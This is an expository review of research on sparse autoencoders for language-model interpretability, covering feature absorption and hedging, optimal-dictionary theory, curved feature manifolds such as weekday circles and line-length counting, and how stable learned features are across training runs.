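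Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent's direction had included part of a feature that now had its own latent, that direction should move as it lost that part. They measured this movement against a copy trained on the same text without the extra latents, and subtracted the movement expected along random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much greater in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, and was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size they tested.

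In one example from the same work, a single latent added to a dictionary of 8,192 came to respond to links to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute that often appears in such links.

Even a dictionary with enough latents can mix features together if too few latents can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18. At 11, the SAE recovered the features exactly. At 18, some latents were mixtures of features, but many were still correct. At 5, every latent was a mixture.

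With an L0 of 5, the wrong dictionary also had a lower mean squared reconstruction error (2.73) than the dictionary of true features limited to the same L0 (4.88). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training that starts there will move away. In a smaller experiment, they started an SAE at the correct solution with an L0 of 1.8 instead of the true value of 2, and it ended up with mixed latents.

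This undermines a common way to compare SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and choose the design with the lowest curve. Such a plot could make a method that found exactly the right features look worse than one that mixed them.

For real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a rough test based on how much the latents overlap. If many latents contain pieces of the same features, their directions will be more alike. In the artificial data, the average overlap was smallest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The latents also worked best as classifiers at an L0 of about 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they conclude that most are too sparse.

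The overlap curve for one layer of Gemma is nearly flat over a wide range, so the test is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one. In the first-letter experiments, which used a different type of dictionary, the cleanest latents appeared at an L0 of about 25 to 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. The idea of a correct L0 also depends on the model's activations being sums of a definite set of features. The artificial data was built that way, but it is uncertain whether a language model's activations have this structure.

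### What every optimal dictionary must look like

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) treats these oddities as consequences of a single optimisation problem, the standard one with squared error, a penalty on total activity, non-negative activities and directions of length one. Dorrell ignores the encoder, lets each activity take its best possible value, and asks what must be true of any dictionary that no small change can improve.

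The central condition is that the other latents must still vary widely enough over the tokens on which a given latent is inactive. How much they must vary depends on the angles between the directions. To see why, suppose that "short" is active only when "starts with S" is. Training can then subtract a little activity from the "starts with S" latent whenever "short" is active and tilt the "short" direction to compensate, which reduces the total activity without adding error. If "short" were sometimes active alone, the same subtraction would make the activity of "starts with S" negative on those tokens, which is not allowed.

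In symbols, let z_j(i) be the activity of latent j on token i, and rescale it as

u_j(i) = z_j(i) ÷ (average of z_j over all tokens) − 1

so that u_j is −1 when latent j is inactive and 0 when it is at its average. Let cos θ_d be the list of cosines between the direction of latent d and the directions of all the latents. The condition is

−cos θ_d ∈ convex hull of { u(i) : z_d(i) = 0 }

The convex hull of a set of points contains all their weighted averages. For a single pair of latents that are sometimes inactive together, the condition reduces to

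1 − cos θ ≤ (highest activity of latent j while latent d is inactive) ÷ (average activity of latent j)

If latent j is never active without latent d, the right-hand side is 0. The inequality then holds only if cos θ is 1, so the two latents must have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both a general latent and a distinct, specific latent nested inside it, even if the model clearly represents both.

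Splitting and absorption both remove the nesting. Splitting replaces the general latent with several specific ones that are never active together. Absorption keeps a general latent but restricts it to cases no specific latent covers, so "starts with S" becomes "starts with S and is not 'short'". Dorrell derives a similar condition for features the dictionary leaves out. If a dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, the dog latent must take on part of the labrador direction, the same mixing that occurs in hedging.

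The theory also explains a pattern Sun and colleagues found in SAEs for Gemma 2. Some latents were active on 10 to 50% of tokens and came in pairs with opposite directions. The pairs disappeared in SAEs that allowed negative activities. Suppose a model represents a quantity that takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often. A single latent that starts from 0 has an average activity of 2. If the dictionary's constant offset is 2 instead, one latent can represent the values above 2 and another the values below it. Their average total activity is only 1.2, which lowers the sparsity penalty, so the single quantity appears as two latents. When the quantity is at its minimum on more than half of the tokens, one latent gives a lower training loss than two, at least if the sparsity penalty is small.

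Adding latents has no natural stopping point either. Whenever two latents with different directions are active on one token, a new latent that points straight at that activation can reconstruct it with less total activity, because one side of a triangle is shorter than the other two combined. In a wide enough dictionary, an optimal solution therefore has at most one active direction per token. Tokens share a latent only if their activations lie on the same ray from the offset, and activations very close to the offset need no latent. The same process splits a curved feature into many latents. Real dictionaries are far narrower than this limit, but the result means that a growing list of increasingly specific latents is not evidence that the model contains that many features.

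Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an ordinary SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. About 3,700 of the latents were fairly active, and none of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition on the kind of web text used for training. Dorrell then applied the same SAE to other layers on the same text.

| Layer | Fraction of variance unexplained | Violating pairs |
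|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 146 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 3 |

Changing the text to French or German Wikipedia or to computer code also produced violations, though changing it to English Wikipedia did not. One latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "Le Monde Diplomatique". On French text it is active so often that a latent for words like "as" and "like" is active only when it is. On Python code, a latent that responds to islands and beaches in ordinary English is active only when a latent for stray spaces is.

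These violations show that a dictionary's divisions suit the data it was trained on and can stop making sense on other data. But the condition is quite insensitive as a warning sign. At layer 7, the share of unexplained variance doubled with no violations, and layer 10 had only three, even though the SAE did worse there than guessing the mean. A pair of latents can pass if the specific one is active alone on just one token. The partly absorbed latents in Chanin and colleagues' artificial data would also pass, because the specific feature sometimes occurred alone.

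The result on the training data is more useful for interpreting SAEs. An optimal dictionary has no nested latents whatever the model does, so their absence from a real dictionary is no evidence that the model lacks nested features. Dorrell notes that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and that they apply to the basic objective but not to all of the newer SAE designs. However, absorption occurs in some of those designs too, so the problem does not seem limited to the basic objective.

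### Changing the training objective

If the objective causes the distortions, a different objective might remove them. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, dropped the requirement to reconstruct the activation. They inserted the SAE's output into the model, ran the remaining layers, and trained the SAE to keep the model's predictions the same. They kept the sparsity penalty and did not change the model's weights.

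The end-to-end SAEs needed far fewer active latents to reach a similar loss. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, an ordinary SAE with an average of 69.4 active latents per token raised the next-token loss by 0.145, while an end-to-end SAE with 27.5 raised it by 0.144. This suggests that ordinary SAEs use many latents for variation that hardly affects the output. An extreme example is the direction for which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents and an end-to-end SAE used two.

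Matching only the output is risky because the altered activation may lead to the same prediction through different computations. Activations in later layers did differ much more from the originals. Braun and colleagues therefore trained another version that also had to reproduce the original activations of later layers. It had an L0 of 36.8 at a loss increase of 0.125, and the later activations stayed much closer to the originals. The end-to-end methods took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

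End-to-end training makes it less likely that a latent describes something irrelevant to the output, but it doesn't remove the cause of absorption. The merged latent for "short" still lowers the sparsity penalty, and because it reconstructs the activation exactly, it also preserves the output.

Matryoshka SAEs address absorption directly. Bussmann and colleagues named them after Russian nesting dolls, because each contains several dictionaries of increasing size. The first might consist of latents 1 to 128, the next of latents 1 to 512, and so on. Training adds up the reconstruction errors of all of them:

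loss = ‖x − x̂₁₂₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₅₁₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂‖²

where x̂₁₂₈ is the reconstruction from the first 128 latents alone. Suppose that "starts with S" is among those 128 and "short" is not. If the "starts with S" latent were inactive on "short", the smallest dictionary would miss the s direction there and its error would rise. The general latent therefore has to stay active.

On artificial data with a known hierarchy, an ordinary SAE absorbed the general features, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered them almost exactly. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than ordinary SAEs with the same L0 of 40 and were better at finding and erasing particular concepts. Their reconstruction was slightly worse, so they would look inferior on the usual plot of error against L0.

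The repair brings back hedging because its smallest dictionaries are narrow SAEs, where hedging is worst. Chanin and colleagues point out that hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it. They made the two effects nearly cancel in a small artificial example by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. On Gemma 2 2B, multiplying the weight by about 0.75 at each step down in size improved several benchmark scores, but one score was better with a higher multiplier. They also show that a single weight cannot always balance the two effects for every feature.

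The hierarchy in a Matryoshka SAE also depends on the researcher, because the chosen dictionary sizes define its levels (Costa, Fel and colleagues, *From Flat to Hierarchical*, 2025). Some versions draw the sizes at random during training, but the researcher still chooses the distribution. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee the same latents across training runs or levels of sparsity. A latent's place among the first 128 is therefore weak evidence that the model itself treats the concept as general, since a different choice of sizes could have put it on another level.

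## What happens to structure that is curved or has several dimensions?

A sparse dictionary treats each feature as one direction. This suits a property such as "this text is in French", but it suits the time of day less well. Midnight comes just after 11 p.m., yet a scale from 0 to 24 puts them at opposite ends. A circle avoids the problem by giving each hour h two coordinates:

(cos(2πh/24), sin(2πh/24))

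A model that stored the time this way would represent the hour as an angle in a plane. Other quantities might lie along an open curve or across a surface. Researchers call any such shape a feature manifold.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, give an example of a surface. They fed seven open models phrases such as "on star charts X sits beside", and used a linear formula to predict each object's position on the celestial sphere from the eight directions in which the activations varied most. In six models the formula worked for objects left out of the fit, with a median error as low as 12 to 21 degrees. This map of the sky was much weaker when the phrases were about something else, such as a star's age. They did not test whether the models use the map.

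If latitude and longitude vary independently, a dictionary can describe them with separate directions and doesn't need a new kind of feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A circle is irreducible in this sense. If a point on a circle of radius 1 has a first coordinate of 0.6, its second must be 0.8 or −0.8, so the two are not independent.

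### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues looked for irreducible features by grouping SAE latents with similar directions, reconstructing activations from one group at a time, and examining the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle in the right order. The SAE had preserved the circles but spread each one over several latents.

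They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day, which is good evidence that the plane carries the information about the day that the model uses. However, a model can have the circle and still do the task poorly. GPT-2 has one but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, compared with 31 for Mistral.

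Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B adds days or months by computing an ordinary sum and converting the result, rather than by turning the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it answers such questions unaided. When they copied it from the question about August into an unrelated sum, the model answered 14.

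The circle of months was present at the word "August", but not at the token and layer where the model did the addition. There, it used circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. So even when a tool finds the right shape and an intervention confirms that it matters, the obvious explanation of the computation can still be wrong.

A circle drawn through seven points also suggests that the positions between them mean something. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation slightly towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activation halfway to the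 next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around the circle in an early layer, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Seven separate labels may therefore describe how the model represents weekdays better than a smooth circle does, and the curve between the days may be an artifact of the analysis. The researchers caution that a concept with only seven values is especially likely to look discrete, so quantities such as colour may behave differently.

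### How a model keeps track of line length

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to predict a break when the next word will not fit. It receives tokens rather than characters, so it must estimate how many characters the line already contains, a count with many possible values, and compare this with the width of earlier lines.

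In a dictionary of ten million latents, the researchers found ten that tracked the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, another from about 45 to 65, and for most counts two were active together. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a curve that twisted through six dimensions. The ten latents reproduced this curve closely, with slight kinks. When the researchers replaced the six-dimensional part of an activation with the average for a different count, the model's prediction about whether to break the line changed.

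A linear probe would have hidden the shape, because it predicted the count very well (an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect) even though the counts do not lie along a straight line.

The curvature has a use, which is easiest to see with circles. Suppose the count and the line width are angles c and w. An attention head, one unit of a layer's attention part, can rotate one circle by a fixed angle δ and then multiply the two vectors together, which gives

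cos(w − c − δ)

This is largest when the count is δ short of the width, so it can signal that the end of the line of text is near. If the count and width were plain numbers on a straight line, the same operation would give a multiple of c × w, which has no peak near the end of the line of text. Gurnee and colleagues found several heads that rotate the actual curve, which is more complicated, in this way, each with a different offset.

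Some of the counting heads respond to "@@", which marks positions in files that compare two versions of a program. Their explanation led the researchers to predict that inserting "@@" into ordinary prose would disrupt the line break. The insertion did divert those heads' attention and disrupt the break, while most other pairs of characters had only a moderate effect.

Gurnee and colleagues needed the dictionary for this work. They had first tried using only probes and patching, but made little progress because they did not know which quantities to look for. The dictionary's latents showed them that the model tracks the count, the width and the remaining space separately.

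But the latents also made the simplest description hard to see. The researchers found dozens that were vaguely about line breaks and could not tell them apart by reading examples. They saw the pattern only after plotting each latent's activity against the character count. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra difficulty of such a fragmented description a "complexity tax". Automatic labelling may not help much. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the study on other models and reports that the labels often missed what the latents do in counting.

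### Covering a circle with latents

A small calculation shows why a dictionary might keep cutting a curve into shorter pieces. Take a circle of radius 1 and n latents whose directions are evenly spaced around it, with only one active at a time. For a point at an angle θ from the nearest direction, the best activity is cos θ, which leaves a squared error of sin²θ. The worst-placed points lie halfway between two directions, at an angle of π/n, so

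worst squared error = sin²(π/n)

If the circle represents the time of day, the result is:

| Latents | Part of the day covered by each | Worst squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 hours | 50% |
| 8 | 3 hours | 14.6% |
| 16 | 90 minutes | 3.8% |
| 64 | 22.5 minutes | 0.24% |

The largest dictionary is by far the most accurate, and its latents would probably get sensible labels such as "around 3 p.m.". But it splits one of the model's variables into 64 items, and the labels alone do not show that the latents form a loop. The boundaries between these latents are also arbitrary, whereas when a hierarchy causes splitting, the narrower latents at least follow distinctions between concepts.

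Allowing two latents to be active removes the error, but the sparsity penalty still favours finer pieces, as Dorrell's analysis implies. With n latents, a point halfway between two neighbouring directions needs a total activity of 1/cos(π/n), which is 1.41 for 4 latents, 1.08 for 8 and 1.001 for 64.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked whether using latents in this way takes them away from rarer features. In their model, a dictionary divides N latents among features to minimise its total loss. The i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^(−β). A large α means that frequency falls quickly as i increases. A small β means that the loss on a feature keeps falling slowly as more latents are added.

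If α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the share of latents that represent a new feature falls towards zero. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold with a small β and all the others were single directions. A dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because nearly all the other latents represented the manifold.

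By this standard, a circle is fairly harmless. Its reconstruction error falls roughly as 1/n², so β is about 2 and extra latents soon stop helping. Shapes with more dimensions are a greater risk. On artificial spheres of six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of only about 0.05. Their most speculative estimate of α, based on how fast language models improve with size, is 0.07 to 0.34, which would put such spheres in the bad regime.

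They leave open whether real dictionaries behave like this, but several observations suggest that most do not. In the artificial data, the dictionaries stopped adding useful latents early if the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle. About two latents per dimension were enough, or four for a circle, which lies in two dimensions. Real weekday activations also vary in distance from the centre.

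Michaud and colleagues also searched the Gemma Scope dictionaries for latents that pointed in almost the same direction, as finely spaced latents would. They found few, and in the dictionary they inspected, each one's nearest neighbour was never active. In Claude, dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges, although some latents also split by line width.

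### The geometry each design assumes

How a dictionary covers a shape also depends on its encoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out the region of activation space in which a latent can be active under three common designs. In a ReLU SAE and its JumpReLU variant, that region lies on one side of a flat boundary, so one latent can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates the concept from everything else.

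A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest entries, so its latents compete with one another, and the region where each latent is active is a wedge that spreads out from the origin. This suits concepts that differ in angle. But k is the same for every input, so the design also assumes that all concepts have the same number of dimensions. In fact, a circle representing the weekdays needs two dimensions, while a simple property needs one.

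These constraints help explain the earlier results. If character counts lay along a straight line, no ReLU latent could be active only from 45 to 65, because a latent active at 50 would also be active at every higher count or every lower one. On a curve that bends enough, a flat boundary can separate a middle stretch from both ends, so a latent can be active only there.

Flat boundaries may also explain why the artificial dictionaries stopped dividing circles when the distance from the centre varied. With a flat boundary, a latent that is active within 18 degrees of its direction at distance 1 is active within 62 degrees at distance 2, and inactive at distance 0.5. Michaud and colleagues used ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries in those tests. A TopK dictionary selects latents by their angle to the input, so it might still divide the circle.

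Hindupur and colleagues report that existing SAE designs missed concepts that did not fit the designs' assumptions, in artificial data and real activations. They built another design, SpaDE, for concepts that flat boundaries cannot separate and that differ in dimension. It found some concepts that the others had missed. They conclude that an SAE "determines what can be seen at all". This seems too strong for a whole dictionary, since the constraints apply to single latents. For example, Engels and colleagues recovered the weekday circle from a group of latents, although no single latent matches it.

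### Reading latents in groups

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) develops this reply. If a dictionary reconstructs activations well, its latents together must preserve the activations' geometry, but people may not be able to read it. In the best case, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole shape. Each latent may instead cover only its own part of the shape, which the paper calls tiling.

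Five SAE designs trained on Llama 3.1 8B mostly produced a messier mixture, in which many overlapping latents jointly represented each shape. Reconstructing a shape took far more latents than the shape had dimensions. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so became active once a decade, while others responded to the decade itself.

Whether such a description is good enough depends on its purpose. A latent for "35 to 55 characters" accurately describes part of the curve, and it may be enough to detect that range. It works poorly for steering, because changing one latent alone tends to push the activation off the curve. Describing the curve with separate latents also makes a computation such as the rotation in Claude look like a long list of unrelated interactions.

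To recover whole shapes, Bhalla and colleagues look for latents whose activity is linked. They record each latent as on (s = 1) or off (s = −1) and fit a model borrowed from the physics of magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

Here hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active. After allowing for the other latents, Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend not to be. A large Jᵢⱼ of either sign suggests that the two latents belong to the same shape. Similarity of direction, which Engels and colleagues used, is less reliable because latents for distant parts of a curve can point in very different directions.

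The method recovered known shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. However, the comparison with other ways of grouping used only three latents from each of three known shapes. Latents that respond to several things also blur the groups. Bhalla and colleagues regard the method as a workaround until dictionaries are designed to find shapes directly. They cite temporal sparse autoencoders, which use the order of the text, whereas an ordinary SAE treats each token's activation separately.

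A shape recovered from a group of latents needs the same checks that Gupta and colleagues applied to weekdays. Researchers must test whether ordinary text produces activations all along the shape, and whether the model's behaviour changes gradually as they move an activation from one end to the other.

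## Is there one correct list of features to find?

Two dictionaries can describe the same circle with different latents, so they can disagree without either being wrong. But many researchers have hoped for a single list of everything a model represents. If they had one, failing to find deception on it would be evidence that the model doesn't represent deception. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls the units on a list canonical if the list is unique and complete and no unit can be divided further.

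### Training the same dictionary twice

The simplest way to test whether there is one correct list is to train a dictionary again with a different seed, the number that determines its random starting weights. If the activations had one best description and training always found it, the new dictionary would differ only in the order of its latents.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the random seed. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the latents of two SAEs one-to-one, maximizing the average cosine similarity of the pairs. They matched the encoder directions and the decoder directions separately, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

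Shared latents need not be nearly identical, since a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees. But two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, and most pairs were clearly either close or unrelated.

Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each, trained on an MLP layer of the small model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of the latents in a typical one of the nine had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

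Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could predict with 86.5% accuracy which passages activated it. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of 0.10 and responded to something unrelated. A sensible label therefore does not guarantee that a second run would produce the same latent, and the absence of a latent from one SAE is weak evidence about the model.

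The overlap also depends on the settings. It fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents could be active at once, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Leask and colleagues had found that 94% of latents matched between ReLU SAEs of the same size on GPT-2, so no single percentage describes SAEs in general.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the training objective's many local optima, solutions that no small change can improve. They suggest that TopK makes this worse because its output can jump. Suppose only one latent can be active, and two candidates have strengths of 5.01 and 5.00. TopK keeps the first and sets the second to zero, but a tiny change in the weights can reverse the choice and alter the whole reconstruction. With ReLU, the reconstruction would change gradually. This explanation is plausible,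 but they did not test it.

They also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Similarities between those SAEs may therefore come partly from the shared seed.

### What the unstable latents contain

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent's direction reappeared. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents reappeared either almost every time or almost never, and the first group was larger.

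Removing the recurring latents did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to compensate for the unstable latents being active less often. The unstable latents tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for recurring latents.

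However, the unstable latents were not just noise, because together they covered a similar region of activation space in each run. Three dimensions are enough to show how this can happen. One dictionary might have the directions

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

and another

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3

Both sets span the same space, but no direction in one has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so by the usual threshold of 0.7 they share no latents. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different seeds often lead to different axes for the same subspace. In GPT-2, though, that subspace had an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's, so it does not narrow down the individual features much.

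Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that one training run is enough to guess which latents will recur. Using six simple statistics, they ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one about 87% of the time, compared with 61% using only how often each latent was active. The best single statistic was how close a latent's direction was to its nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions recurred more often, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

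Some instability results from short training. Lim and colleagues excluded latents that recurred in only some of the runs and classed 15% of the rest as stable after 50 million tokens of training, and 76% after a billion.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to compare GPT-2 dictionaries with between 768 and 98,304 latents. For each latent in a larger dictionary, they found the most similar latent in a smaller one. If their cosine similarity was below 0.7, they called the larger dictionary's latent novel, and adding it to the smaller dictionary usually reduced the reconstruction error. If the similarity was higher, adding the latent usually increased the error, because the smaller dictionary then represented the same content twice. Instead of adding these latents, they swapped them in for the similar ones in the smaller dictionary.

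Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the dictionary of 768. Adding all of them to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. One of the novel latents responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary had no similar latent. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete. But many of the other latents in larger dictionaries repackaged content that the smaller ones already had. Some resembled several smaller latents at once, as a latent for "red triangle" would resemble separate latents for "red" and "triangle".

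To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. They used 49,152 directions from a GPT-2 SAE and allowed 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

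The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. This supports the idea that some latents in large dictionaries are combinations of latents in small ones.

The meta-SAE result is weaker evidence that the model itself builds "Einstein" out of these parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and it has the same bias towards sparse descriptions as the SAE it analyses. The direction for "Einstein" might overlap with the one for "scientist" just because the two concepts are related, even if later layers process "Einstein" as a single unit. Researchers would have to intervene on the parts separately to tell these cases apart. In either case, whether "Einstein" appears on the list of features depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose, which is still a problem for anyone who wants a single list.

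### Making dictionaries agree

If training has too much freedom, one remedy is to restrict it. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require every dictionary direction to stay close to a weighted average of real activations. They first group the activations into 32,000 clusters and put the cluster centres in a matrix C. The dictionary is then

D = WC + Λ

where each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, and Λ is a small correction. Without Λ, every dictionary entry would lie in the convex hull of the cluster centres. An ordinary SAE has no such restriction and can learn directions far from any real activation.

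Fel and colleagues trained each type of SAE four times on DINOv2, a vision model, and measured the average cosine similarity between the best-matched latents across runs. It was 0.54 for ordinary TopK SAEs and 0.93 for archetypal ones. Reconstruction was almost equally good, as the TopK SAE explained 89.5% of the variance and the archetypal one explained 89.3%.

A high stability score alone doesn't show that the latents are right, because a dictionary that training could not change at all would also be perfectly stable. In the published pseudocode, W also starts from the same values in every run, which could make the runs more alike.

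Another experiment is more convincing because the researchers knew the correct answer. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, such as different gems, and gave each dictionary exactly as many latents as there were kinds of object. They checked how accurately the best latent for each object detected it. Average accuracy was 81 to 83% for TopK SAEs and 94 to 96% for archetypal ones, depending on the vision model. In practice nobody knows the right number of latents, and these experiments did not include language models.

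Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often. After brief tuning, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. But further training made some of its latents less reproducible, which suggests that unstable latents help a little with reconstruction.

### When only one answer is possible

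A problem is identifiable if the data and the objective together allow only one answer. If all we know about two numbers is that they add up to 10, we cannot identify them. If we also know that the first is 4 larger than the second, they must be 7 and 3.

Sparsity can supply the extra information needed to choose a dictionary. Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers. Without a sparsity requirement, any two non-parallel directions can describe every activation. But if each token has only one of two features, the activations lie along two lines, and only the directions of those lines can describe every activation with a single latent. If the two features always occurred together in the same proportion, the activations would lie along one line, and no method could separate the features.

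There is also a limit on how many features can be active. Suppose two different lists of feature strengths, z and z′, each have at most k nonzero entries and produce the same activation. Their difference, z − z′, has at most 2k nonzero entries and must produce zero. So if no combination of up to 2k feature directions cancels out, only one list is possible for each activation. This requires 2k to be no larger than the number of dimensions. (It also assumes that we know the directions. Finding those takes sufficiently varied data as well.)

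The limit may help explain a result from Lim and colleagues. They trained dictionaries on the 512-dimensional activations of Pythia-70M. After a billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable with k = 64 and 56% with k = 128, but only 3% with k = 256, where 2k reaches 512. The limit is not the whole explanation, because most latents in the k = 256 dictionary were rarely or never active. Among the rest, about 16% were stable.

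Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when a network trained to classify inputs must represent the underlying properties of those inputs in a recoverable form. They assume that the label probabilities depend on these properties through a linear formula followed by a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, and that training reaches the best possible loss. They prove that if the layer has enough dimensions, its activations must be a linear function of the properties, apart from anything that doesn't affect the network's output. If it has too few, the best representation is generally nonlinear. A sparse method can recover each property individually when the layer is large enough, at most k properties are active at once, and no combination of up to 2k of them cancels out.

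Zhou and Klindt's simulations show that even a unique answer can be hard to find. A supervised method recovered the properties almost perfectly. Unsupervised dictionary learning, which is closer to what an SAE does, reached an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true properties when only one was active at a time, and did notably worse when more were active. The theorems describe the layer that feeds the output, but researchers train most SAEs on earlier layers. Zhou and Klindt think the biggest gap is the assumption that a true set of sparse properties exists at all, and they suspect that neither data nor theory can settle whether it does.

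*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K features, that groups of up to 2K directions never come close to cancelling, and that the features occur in every combination of K with varied strengths. It proves that, under these assumptions, no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer active latents. A dictionary with fewer latents in total would sometimes need at least twice as many active at once.

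Real dictionaries are too small to include every feature, and their reconstructions are only approximate. A second theorem addresses this case. Number the features from most to least common, and let pᵢ be the fraction of inputs that contain feature i. If the features are not too strongly correlated and the dictionary has the right K, a nearly optimal dictionary with m latents recovers feature i whenever

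pᵢ ≥ C × (the sum of p for all features after the m-th)

where C is a constant. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones. The guarantee is fairly weak. If frequency falls with the square of a feature's rank, making the dictionary 100 times larger guarantees only about 10 times as many features, although many more were recovered in simulations.

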